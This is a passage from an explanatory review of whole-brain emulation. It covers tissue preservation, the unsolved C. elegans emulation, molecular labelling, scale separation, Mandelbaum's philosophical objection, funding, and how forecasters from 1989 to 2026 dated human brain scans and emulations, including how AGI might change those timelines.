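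Preservation can distort the clues to a synapse's strength. Korogod, Petersen and Knott (2015), in *Ultrastructural analysis of adult mouse neocortex comparing aldehyde perfusion with cryo fixation*, compared chemically fixed mouse cortex with cortex frozen rapidly under high pressure. The frozen tissue had more space between cells and more sacs docked at the synapse's membrane, a position associated with being ready for release. Counts of docked sacs in chemically fixed tissue would therefore be too low. A uniform error would be easy to correct, but one that varied from synapse to synapse would hide real differences in strength.

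### Why there is still no accepted worm emulation

The worm *C. elegans* is the obvious test of whether wiring is enough to model a brain, because its wiring was mapped in 1986 and any laptop could store a model of its roughly 300 neurons. But Sandberg and Bostrom noted in 2008 that modellers still lacked detailed recordings from these tiny neurons, so they did not know how each one responds to its inputs.

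The worm also uses signals that its wiring diagram omits. Neuromodulators are chemicals that change how neurons respond, sometimes across a whole circuit. They can switch a neuron from steady firing to bursts, or silence a circuit entirely. Mandelbaum's *Everything and More* (2022), a philosophical critique of whole-brain emulation, cites a review which found that every neuron and synapse in the worm's connectome is subject to neuromodulators. Researchers discovered only in 2008 that the worm also uses protons as a signal in its defecation rhythm.

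Models based on the worm's wiring already reproduce some of its behaviours, so Mandelbaum goes too far in concluding that we still have little idea what any of its connections do. Zanichelli and colleagues also report that models of the whole fly brain reproduce the known activity of some circuits. These are successes for wiring diagrams, but a modeller who already knows how a circuit behaves can adjust the model to match. Predicting how one particular animal will behave in a new situation would be much stronger evidence.

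New benchmarks come closer to that by testing how well models predict a brain's future activity. They provide recordings of past activity along with the connectome, so a good score would not show that a model could make the same predictions from a scan alone. For a human brain, the scan may be nearly all the data available. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recordings of single cells to cover only a small part of large brains for the foreseeable future.

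Recording more activity may not be enough even for the worm, because many different settings of a model can fit the same recordings. Researchers have proposed using light to switch individual neurons on and off while watching the others, which would show cause and effect directly. Very few datasets combine wiring and activity from the same animal, and those that do often lack molecular detail. Researchers have had the worm's wiring diagram for 40 years without producing an accepted emulation, but this doesn't rule out one based on wiring, activity and molecular data from the same worm, which no one has tried yet.

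### What molecular labels could add

Labeling AMPA receptors could reveal silent synapses, which lack them. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed doing this with array tomography, which stains the same slices repeatedly. Each round uses glowing antibodies that stick to a chosen protein. After the last round, an electron microscope images the slices. If the images show a synapse where no antibodies stuck to AMPA receptors, the synapse is probably silent.

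Expansion microscopy can combine labels with tracing more directly because it already uses light, but there are many proteins to label. At three per round, labelling the products of 143 channel genes would take 48 rounds of staining and imaging. Cells also combine and modify these proteins in many ways.

A scan might need far fewer labels if each type of neuron has a characteristic mixture of proteins. Researchers could measure living neurons of every type in detail, then use a few labels in the scan to identify each cell's type. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that different types have distinctive patterns of gene activity, and that the activity of some ion channel genes matches the currents measured in the cell. But they also cite an estimate of up to 10,000 types, and neurons of the same type vary. Knowing only the cell types would also leave out what an individual has learned, which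 probably depends on differences between synapses.

Labels work only if the molecules they bind to survive preservation. *Biostasis*, a research roadmap for preserving people, notes that aldehydes keep the tissue's shape very well but alter its molecules. Garrood and colleagues add that antibodies gradually stop recognising some of these molecules when tissue is stored in fluid for a long time, which is one reason to store fixed brains in a freezer. A brain could therefore still be traceable long after it had become too degraded to label.

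If images of membranes do not reveal function, a scan made only with an electron microscope could still produce a connectome on schedule. Emulation would have to wait for a second kind of scan. Researchers who had kept their slices might be able to stain them again, but those who had removed each layer with an ion beam would need another brain.

### Can a model ignore the smallest parts?

Some systems have scale separation, which lets a model leave out the finest detail. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser. Engineers can predict its light accurately without following every atom. A turbulent fluid lacks this separation, so small swirls keep affecting large ones and a simulation has to include them all. If brains are like turbulent fluids in this respect, whole-brain emulation is infeasible at any practical level of detail.

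In one experiment, stimulating a single neuron could influence an animal's decision, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that an emulation needs more detail than currently proposed. Most proposals already model the brain in much finer detail than single neurons, so they would include the one that was stimulated. An emulation also doesn't have to make the same choice as the original every time. Brains are noisy, so the model only needs to act within the range that the original would have shown with different noise.

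Emulating a small piece of nervous system at several levels of detail, and seeing when its behaviour stops matching the real tissue's, would show how much detail an emulation needs. Until someone does this, the best available evidence is Sandberg and Bostrom's informal estimates from 2008. The table gives their estimate of whether an emulation needs each feature, and what that would mean for a scan.

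| Feature | Needed for emulation? | What it would mean for a scan |
|---|---|---|
| Brief changes in synapses after repeated firing | Very likely | More properties to infer for each synapse |
| Undiscovered transmitters and ion channels | Very likely | More molecules to identify and label |
| Spinal cord | Likely | About 2.5% more tissue by weight |
| Chemical signals that drift between cells | Somewhat likely | Accurate images of the spaces between cells |
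| Signalling by glia, the brain's support cells | Possible | Little extra imaging, but more cells to model |
| Activity at the moment of scanning | Very unlikely | Most proposed scanning methods would fail |
| Quantum computation | Very unlikely | All scanning methods then conceived would fail |

Simulating chemical signals that drift between cells requires knowing the shape of the spaces they drift through. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that a high-resolution scan would show this fairly easily. That is less certain because Korogod and colleagues found that chemical fixation shrinks these spaces. Modellers would have to correct for the shrinkage or preserve the tissue another way.

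### Mandelbaum's objection

Mandelbaum argues that an emulation based on the connectome would leave out things that matter to the mind. Drugs can make a person calm, excited or sleepy without changing any wiring. Hormones such as testosterone, which come partly from outside the brain, also influence behaviour. Functionalists, who believe that mental states depend only on what a system does, must therefore look for the relevant functions below the level of neurons. The lower that level is, the more data a scan must collect, and the project becomes unworkable if the scan has to capture single molecules.

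The alternative is what Mandelbaum calls the biological theory, on which consciousness depends on the brain's chemistry and not just on its functions. A computer could then copy the functions and still feel nothing. Mandelbaum claims only that nobody has ruled this theory out. If it is true, emulations might also lack desires, because wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. Without desires, they might have no reason to act, and perhaps no real beliefs either.

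The argument about drugs and hormones is strong against the idea that a wiring diagram is enough, but weaker against the roadmap, because levels 4 to 6, where the workshop wanted to stop, already include more than wiring. Sandberg and Bostrom rate undiscovered neuromodulators as very likely to matter, but expect them to cause only minor problems for the model because their effects should resemble those already known. A model could represent a hormone as a changing concentration without following each molecule, but it would still need data on which cells have receptors for it, so Mandelbaum's point strengthens the case for molecular labels.

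A scan cannot settle whether the biological theory is true. Sandberg and Bostrom deliberately set consciousness aside and ask whether the emulation behaves like the original. If it reproduces every internal cause of a person's actions, it should act as the person would, including working towards goals, whether or not it feels anything. Mandelbaum's claim that it would do nothing seems to require that feelings affect behaviour through some process that the emulation does not copy. In that case the emulation is inaccurate, and scale separation has failed at the chosen level. If the theory is true but behaviour is unaffected, the date of a scan would not change and the scan could still produce a working emulation, although it would fail anyone who hoped to survive as one.

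### Losing the activity of the moment

Some information, such as a telephone number someone is keeping in mind, exists only while neurons are active. Sandberg and Bostrom expect an emulation to lose this information, along with short-lived chemical changes at synapses, and to wake with no memory of the time just before the scan.

Future Timeline (2026) argues that the rest of the mind would survive, since some victims of near-drowning in very cold water had no brain activity for a time and still regained their memories and personality. It also mentions an experiment in which researchers restored electrical activity to mouse brain tissue after freezing it. Whatever makes someone a particular person must therefore be stored in a form that lasts while the brain is inactive.

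This is good evidence that the activity itself is unnecessary, so it supports scanning a dead brain. But it leaves open how much the scan must record. The people who recovered kept every molecule in their brains, and their memories could have survived in protein states that an electron microscope cannot see. If momentary activity did turn out to be essential, faster microscopes would not help, and no destructive scan of the kind described so far could produce an emulation.

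### Who pays for progress?

Computers improved steadily for decades partly because billions of people bought them. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that scanning has no comparable market. Microscopes and brain models depend on research grants and specialist uses, so their funding is smaller and less steady. A few tasks, such as handling huge numbers of tissue blocks and measuring function from images, are useful almost only for mapping large brains. Sandberg and Bostrom consider these the hardest to forecast because so few people work on them.

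Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if related work is included. In a field this small, one decision can have a large effect, as when the American government cancelled the funding for Harvard's mouse project. Progress can also be sudden. The method that preserved the pig brain began as an attempt to win a $100,000 prize, and the new stain for mouse brains raised the possible sample volume 500-fold from a cubic millimetre. A trend drawn through earlier sample sizes would not have predicted that increase.

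The steps also depend on different industries. Tracing benefits from graphics processors and AI methods developed for much larger markets, so it may keep improving even if neuroscience budgets shrink. Staining and cutting have no such support. Microscopes have some, because chip makers also have uses for electron beams, but their interest has not produced the 1,000-beam microscope that the roadmap expected.

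Large investors could change the pace if they expected to profit from emulation. They would probably want convincing demonstrations first, and to know what they would own at the end. Advanced AI could speed progress up or slow it down. Sandberg and Bostrom thought it might greatly speed up neuroscience, but also that human-level AI would remove some of the scientific and economic reasons for emulating a brain.

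Slower progress would delay a scan but not make it less useful. At the slowest rate calculated earlier, by about 2039 a thousand beam-deflection microscopes would be fast enough to image a human brain in five years. If their speed doubles only every five years, that date moves to about 2051, unless someone buys 45 times as many microscopes.

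## What dates have forecasters given, and how did they reach them?

Most dated forecasts put the first emulation of a human brain between the 2040s and the 2070s. Few people have dated the scan separately. One forecast from 1989 put it no later than about 2009, and one from 2024 puts it between about 2049 and 2074. None of the forecasters who explained their method extended a trend in microscopes. Most used the falling price of computers or their own judgement, so their dates are weak evidence about when microscopes will be fast enough.

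### A billion-dollar scan by 2009

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle, who later took part in the Oxford workshop, published a detailed plan for a destructive scan in *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures* (1989). The scan was meant to produce a complete wiring diagram of a human brain for less than $1 billion. He expected this to be possible within 10 to 20 years, between 1999 and 2009.

The plan used voxels of 10 nanometres a side, or 1.3×10²¹ in a human brain, which is close to the roadmap's count. The slices would be a micrometre thick, so technicians would have to cut only about 70,000. To see inside such thick slices, the microscopes would tilt each one and combine about 300 views. Imaging would take three years with a thousand microscopes, which at $500,000 each would use half the budget.

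On that schedule, each microscope had to record about 41 billion pixels per second. Merkle checked that existing microscopes produced enough electrons for this, and suggested spinning the slices past the beam on a disk while magnetic coils held the image steady. The design was new, but Merkle thought it was conceptually simple. Microscopes are still far slower than the schedule required, and the beam-deflection microscope averages about 300 million pixels per second, nearly 140 times less.

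The forecast for computing was much better. Merkle estimated that analysing the images would cost $340 billion at the prices of the time, and assumed the cost would fall 100-fold per decade, to $34 million after 20 years. The trends that Sandberg and Bostrom later measured imply a cost of about $1 million to $250 million by 2009, so computing would have fitted the budget.

It was harder to predict when the software would be ready. Merkle argued that programs would eventually trace neurons because people already could, but admitted that this did not show whether developing them would take years or centuries. Merkle hoped that within about a decade software could analyse a cube of brain tissue 100 micrometres wide without help. In 2024 Collins and colleagues still described fully automatic tracing as an unsolved problem. The trend behind Merkle's date held up, but the date failed because the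 trend covered only computers.

### The roadmap's dates for computers

Sandberg and Bostrom also used computing trends. For each level of detail, they estimated how many operations per second a computer would need to model a human brain in real time, and when $1 million would buy a computer that fast. A $1 billion project would reach the same speed 19 years sooner on the trend for ordinary computers, or 11 years sooner on the trend for supercomputers.

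| Level of detail | Operations per second | Ordinary computers, $1 million | Ordinary computers, $1 billion | Supercomputers, $1 million | Supercomputers, $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (spiking neurons) | 10¹⁸ | 2042 | 2023 | 2019 | 2008 |
| 5 (electrophysiology) | 10²² | 2068 | 2049 | 2033 | 2022 |
| 6 (metabolome) | 10²⁵ | 2087 | 2068 | 2044 | 2033 |
| 9 (distribution of complexes) | 10³⁰ | 2119 | 2100 | 2063 | 2052 |

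*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* concluded that human emulation should be possible before mid-century if simulating the brain's electrophysiology (level 5) is detailed enough, and emulation of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. This assumes either a large budget or the faster trend in computing, because on the slower trend $1 million worth of ordinary computers would not reach level 5 until 2068.

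We can already check some of the dates for level 4. According to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, the 2026 LessWrong post cited earlier, an H100 (a chip widely used for AI) performs 67 trillion suitable operations per second and rents for about $2 an hour. A level 4 model would need about 15,000 of these chips, at $30,000 an hour. $1 million would rent them for a day and a half, so the supercomputer date of 2019 was too early. But $1 billion would rent them for almost four years, which fits the 2023 date for ordinary computers.

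Counting operations still understates how hard it is to simulate a brain. Schons describes a 2024 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 processors that ran at 1/120 of real-time speed, mainly because the processors had to wait for one another's messages.

The estimate for level 5, a model with realistic electrical behaviour, has also fallen. The LessWrong post uses 1.4×10¹⁹ operations per second, about 1/700 of the roadmap's figure. It divides each neuron into five compartments, whereas the roadmap assumed about 10,000. With the lower figure, the roadmap's trends would give 2050 instead of 2068 for ordinary computers, and 2022 instead of 2033 for supercomputers. Nobody knows whether five compartments are enough, and this choice alone can move the date by up to 18 years.

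The only date in the roadmap's tables that concerns a scan is 2043, by which time $1 million should buy enough storage for compressed electron microscope images of a whole human brain.

### Sandberg's simulation of 100,000 futures

Six years later, *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) added scanning and neuroscience to the calculation. A Monte Carlo model picks a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to show how the results vary.

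Each run picks a required level of detail, usually close to level 5, and a computing budget between $1 million and $1 billion. It also draws one possible future for the price of computing, using a curve that is fitted to past prices and eventually levels off. Together, these determine the date when the budget buys enough computing power.

The run also picks a year within the next 30 when researchers move from scanning small samples to an industrial effort aimed at whole brains. Scanning a human brain then takes about 10 years, with a standard deviation of 10. Sandberg based this on large engineering projects such as the mapping of the human genome, and used no trend in microscopes. Learning to turn the scan into a working model starts in the same year but has a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years. An emulation needs all three:

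**emulation date = latest of (computing date, scanning date, neuroscience date)**

Among the runs of Sandberg's model that produced an emulation, the median date was 2064, and the middle half fell between 2053 and 2080. Only 2.4% came before 2040. Computing was the last obstacle in 56% of runs, neuroscience in 35% and scanning in 8%. Sandberg says these shares depend heavily on the model, which he describes as largely a way of combining his own guesses.

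### The scanning date inside the model

Sandberg does not give an average date for the scan, but the inputs imply one. If every start date from 2014 to 2044 is equally likely, the average start is 2029. The average duration is 11.7 years rather than 10, because about one draw in six is negative and Sandberg drops the minus sign.

**average scanning date = 2029 + 11.7 ≈ 2041**

The same sum shows how much the date depends on each guess. In the table, the second number in the duration column is the standard deviation.

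| Start of the industrial effort | Duration (years) | Average scanning date |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2044 (Sandberg's inputs) | 10 ± 10 | 2041 |
| 2014–2024 | 10 ± 10 | 2031 |
| 2014–2074 | 10 ± 10 | 2056 |
| 2014–2044 | 20 ± 10 | 2049 |
| 2014–2044 | 30 ± 10 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 10 ± 10 | 2035 |
| 2027–2044 | 10 ± 10 | 2047 |
| 2027–2057 | 10 ± 10 | 2054 |

The last three rows update the model to late 2026. Someone who thinks the industrial effort began with the American BRAIN CONNECTS programme in 2023 would expect a human scan in about 2035. Counting that programme as the start seems generous, since its trials cover about 2% of a mouse brain. If the effort has not begun, dropping the start dates that have already passed moves the average to 2047. Giving researchers a new 30-year window in which to start moves it to 2054.

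The inputs also explain why scanning was so rarely the last obstacle. With start dates spread evenly, the scan comes after 2064 in only about 3% of runs. In about 5% of runs the scan takes less than a year, which is implausible for a human brain. The model also leaves out the cost of scanning, since its budget covers only computers. The 8% therefore reflects an optimistic guess about scanning and is poor evidence that scanning will be easy.

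The trend in microscope speed gives a date similar to the one from Sandberg's inputs. As calculated earlier, a thousand beam-deflection microscopes would become fast enough to scan a whole brain in five years sometime between 2032 and 2039. If the scan started then, it would finish between 2037 and 2044, not counting delays in slicing or tracing.

### Why the median can move by fifty years

Sandberg also ran the model with another set of computing prices, collected by the economist William Nordhaus, and with an exponential trend that never levels off. He kept the inputs for scanning and neuroscience the same.

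| Computing trend | Median emulation date | Middle half | Runs in which computers never become fast enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main data, levelling off | 2064 | 2053–2080 | 20% |
| Nordhaus data, levelling off | 2059 | 2047–2074 | 51% |
| Steady exponential | 2115 | 2101–2129 | none |

The exponential gives the latest date because it follows the slower long-term trend and doesn't capture the faster progress after 2000. Changing the curve alone moves the median by 51 years, far more than any of the scanning changes in the previous table moves the scan date.

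The medians leave out the runs that never produce an emulation. Including them moves the main model's median from 2064 to the early 2070s. With the Nordhaus data, fewer than half of all runs ever succeed, so the median of 2059 is much more optimistic than the full result. Sandberg warns against treating the failure rates as serious estimates of whether emulation is possible.

Scanning was the last obstacle in 17% of the successful runs with the Nordhaus data, about twice the share in the main model, although the assumptions about scanning were the same. The crude guess about scanning matters more if computers stop being a limit. In the runs where scanning came last, computing would already be cheap when the first scan succeeded, so Sandberg expects that people might make many copies of the few brains scanned.

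### Dates that rest on judgement

Eth, Foust and Whale (2014), in *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, asked whether emulation would arrive by 2063. They identified four necessary technologies: scanning, turning the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and surroundings. They built four scenarios around the two factors they found most uncertain: the culture around emulation, which could be cooperative or competitive, and the development of tiny probes to collect data inside a living brain. Collecting data this way is a different problem from scanning a dead brain.

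They thought the most likely scenario was that emulation would be achieved and people would use it fairly cooperatively. Their main technical uncertainty was about probes, so faster electron microscopes would do little to confirm or refute their forecast.

Collins and colleagues think either electron or expansion microscopy could produce a mouse connectome within about a decade. They say expansion microscopy might produce a human connectome in 25 to 50 years, though they call this highly uncertain, and they think electron microscopy is unlikely to do so for a very long time.

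They base their forecast of 25 to 50 years mostly on how long they think expansion microscopy needs to mature, and do not derive it from their scan times. Their estimated scan time of 34 years for the fastest light microscopes happens to fall in the same range, but ten times the money would cut it to 3.4 years. They also recommend exploring X-ray methods before anyone spends enormous sums on a human connectome.

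Schons's forecast is the most optimistic recent one from someone who has studied the whole process. Schons expects the first convincing emulation of a mouse in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and of a human by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. Both dates depend on first emulating a brain of under a million neurons, such as a fly's, which Schons expects within three to eight years. The error bars add ten years for the mouse and 20 to 50 for the human, so the human date could slip to the late 2090s.

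In 2023 Schons thought the idea absurd. Schons changed that assessment because of expansion microscopy, E11 Bio's protein codes and Google's proofreading software, and believes that together they could deliver a mouse connectome in about five years for $100 million. Schons also led the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, to which 41 experts contributed, so the forecast draws on wide knowledge of the field. But the forecast is for a generic brain assembled from many individuals' data. Schons considers copying a particular person more speculative and gives no date for it.

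Other estimates are later. In 2025, a neuroscientist quoted in Slashdot's *Uploading the Human Mind Could One Day Become a Reality, Predicts Neuroscientist* said they would be "shocked" if mind uploading worked within 100 years, but thought it might work within 200.

Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) pools the predictions of 173 people on a forecasting website. In late 2025 the combined estimate was November 2073, with a range from January 2042 to 2207 that is more informative than the exact month. Many of the forecasters will not live to see the question resolved, so they have little reason to study it closely.

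*Human whole brain emulation before 2100?*, a small play-money market, stood at 80% in 2025. It pays out only if more than 75% of philosophers of mind agree that the emulated person's identity has survived, and that agreement may be harder to achieve than the emulation.

| Forecast | Event | Method | Date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | Human connectome | Costed plan and computing trend | 1999–2009 | Missed |
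| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Human emulation | Computing trends | Before 2050 | Open; implies simple mammals by 2030–2040 |
| Eth and colleagues, 2014 | Human emulation | Scenarios | By 2063 | Open |
| Sandberg, 2014 | Human emulation | Monte Carlo model | 2064 (median) | Open |
| Collins and colleagues, 2024 | Human connectome | Judgement | 2049–2074 | Open; implies a mouse connectome by about 2034 |
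| Metaculus, 2025 | Human emulation | Pooled predictions | 2073 | Open |
| Schons, 2026 | Generic human emulation | Judgement | Late 2040s | Open; implies a fly-sized emulation by 2029–2034 |

The human dates are too far off to test soon, but three of the forecasts imply results in animals by 2040. If there is no mouse connectome in 2034, for example, the human dates from Collins and colleagues will look too early as well.

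### Could AI speed up the scan?

All these dates could change if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. *Brain uploading by October 2028?* (Clark, 2025), a mailing-list post, relays an AI forecast in which brain uploading becomes an emerging technology in April 2028 and an existing one that October.

The LessWrong post describes what would have to happen between AGI and the first human emulation. It assumes that AI designs the experiments and makes tracing and proofreading almost free, so that only physical work takes time.

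| Step after AGI | Time | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Learn how neurons compute and change | 3–12 months | Each batch of lab-grown neurons takes 1–3 months to mature |
| Scan and emulate a mouse, then check its behaviour | 2–4 months | Each correction takes weeks to months |
| Scan a human brain | 2–4 months | Chemical preparation and the supply of microscopes |

The steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. The post's own estimate is about six months at the very best and quite possibly more than a year, although its summary gives several years. If the steps take 7 to 20 months, AGI would have to arrive between about February 2027 and March 2028 for uploading to exist by October 2028.

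Even the longer total looks optimistic. The post estimates that a three-month scan would take about 64,000 fast light microscopes, four times as many as a one-year scan, at a cost of $11–16 billion. Factories now make only a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. They would have to expand enormously while the experiments on neurons were still running, and someone would first have to make the fast microscopes sharp enough. The post describes building the microscopes as a modest industrial task, limited mainly by the supply of parts.

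Schons doubts that AI would shorten the work so much. The process has dozens of interdependent steps, and speeding up a few would not speed up the rest. Chemistry and physics limit how fast much of the tissue work can go, and some of the skills take years of laboratory practice. Schons adds that new findings could create more work, for example if researchers discover that a model needs hundreds of molecular labels rather than a few.

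That discovery would lengthen a three-month scan to 8 to 13 years, because imaging 200 labels would take 33 to 50 rounds at the post's figure of four to six labels per round. To finish in three months, the project would have to buy 33 to 50 times as many microscopes.

The two forecasts conflict less than they seem to. The post largely accepts Schons's dates for a world without AGI, and agrees that physical work would be the main limit once AGI exists. The forecasts differ mostly over how many rounds of experiments would be needed, which no one can know before trying to emulate a small animal.

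AI might also invent a better way to scan, but the post argues that this is unlikely. The scan has to collect petabytes of information spread through 1.2 litres of tissue in features about 15 nanometres across, and no known signal could carry that much out of a living brain without damaging it. The post also gives X-rays worse prospects than Collins and colleagues do. It estimates that X-rays would need millions of years to scan a human brain at the speeds achieved so far. That estimate fairly describes current X-ray scans, but it is a weak argument against a method whose resolution has improved quickly.

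### Could AI make the scan unnecessary?

In 1989 Merkle hoped that brain scans would help people build AI. No one knew whether inventing intelligence from scratch would take years or centuries, and copying what had already evolved might be quicker.

Few forecasters now expect brain emulation to be the first route to human-level digital intelligence. In late 2025, the forecast on Metaculus' *Will human brain emulation be the first successful route* (2016) was 1%. The LessWrong post predicts AGI within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10, and describes a scan of a human brain by then as very unlikely.

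If AGI comes first, the economic case for emulation is much weaker. The post estimates that one emulation would need about 20,000 H100 chips, cost $40,000 an hour, and run at up to five times human speed. The work a human does in an hour would therefore cost $8,000 to $40,000, or 40 to 200 times the rate of a senior professional. AI systems would cost even less than the professional. These figures assume current chip prices, which may fall, but that would make AI cheaper too.

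The post also estimates that investing $100 million before AGI would make emulation arrive only about 0.3 months sooner after AGI, because AI would soon redo most of the research. It says that spending on the scale of today's AI investment, hundreds of billions of dollars, could bring emulation forward substantially even without AGI, but considers such spending unlikely.

Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* gave a 1.5% chance in late 2024, from 49 forecasters, with a range from 0.1% to 30%. This is hard to reconcile with a path that takes one or two years, unless the forecasters expect the physical work to go much more slowly or doubt that anyone would pay for it. If they are right about demand, scanning a human brain could become possible soon after AGI and still not happen for decades, because the main remaining customers would be people who want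 a copy of a particular person.
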